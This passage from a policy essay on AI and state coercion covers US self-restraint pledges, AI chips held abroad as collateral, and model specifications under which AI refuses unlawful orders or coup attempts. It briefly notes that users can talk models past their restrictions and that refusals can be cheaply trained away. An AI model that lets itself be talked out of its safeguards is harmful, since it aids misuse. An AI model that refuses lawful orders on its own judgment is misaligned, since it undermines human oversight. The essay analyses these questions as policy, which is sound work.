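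Such a pledge would also have to go further than the restraint Patell and Guest describe, because a country could keep a promise never to threaten another's survival and still threaten to disable the other's data centers in a dispute over fishing rights. Patell and Guest also warn that if the United States became good at binding itself, its adversaries might coerce it into more and more commitments. They therefore suggest looking for methods suited to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty.

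Patell and Guest's near-term proposals would mostly restrain a president from within the US government. Congress could require consultation before a first strike, and it could replace the vague deadline for reporting some covert actions with a fixed one. The Pentagon could give legislators more information about secret weapons derived from AI. None of these would be enough alone, but Patell and Guest think several together might reassure a rival that was unsure whether dominance was possible or whether the United States wanted it. They are much less hopeful about reassuring a rival that was certain of both.

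For that harder case, Patell and Guest consider putting American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked someone. This closely resembles the data centers in Mongolia, though here the chips serve as collateral for their owner's promise of good behaviour. An aggressive superpower might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest also describe a mechanism that would cut power to important military data centers if it detected an American first strike. A rival might trigger it with false evidence, and they doubt that the United States would currently give up so much sovereignty.

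Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. If so, they would have less reason to build sabotage tools, but the temptation to use existing ones in other disputes would remain.

### Limits set by suppliers and models

The last possible limit is that the AI, or the company that makes it, refuses to take part. This could restrain people who don't need to fear a foreign response to what they do at home, such as a head of government whose officials obey every order or a small group of insiders.

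Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They liken this to treaty-following AI, which would act within its country's international agreements. Some legal scholars have proposed a broader rule that AI agents should refuse unlawful orders, much as soldiers are supposed to. Plan A would eventually go further by giving AI control of nuclear weapons around 2040, once people were very confident that it shared human values. The AI would then refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

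Current methods of training models to refuse requests are far from reliable enough to prevent their use against rival AI projects. Users can often talk models into doing things their developers have forbidden, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply train its refusals away. A government would probably want a version without refusals for its own hackers. Patell and Guest propose that the government minimise access to such versions and audit their use. Foreign rivals would still struggle to verify that no unrestricted copy existed.

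A model may also lack the information it needs to refuse. An order to gain control of a data center's network and leave a way back in would be the same whether officials intend to stop a dangerous training run or to demand lower tariffs two years later. The threat may come from a trade negotiator who never uses the model. A rule that models obey only lawful orders works best when the harm is clear from the order, as it would be in an instruction to black out a city. The rule is weakest where governments disagree about the law, as they do over planting hidden access.

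Companies can set limits in their contracts instead. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits. The dispute showed that a government may push hard to remove a restriction and that a company may accept serious commercial harm to keep it.

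Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have stopped a threat against foreign data centers, because human operators could set up the access and the victims would not be American. To prevent this kind of coercion, a company would need a rule about what its customer could demand in return for not attacking, and a way to learn what the customer's diplomats were saying.
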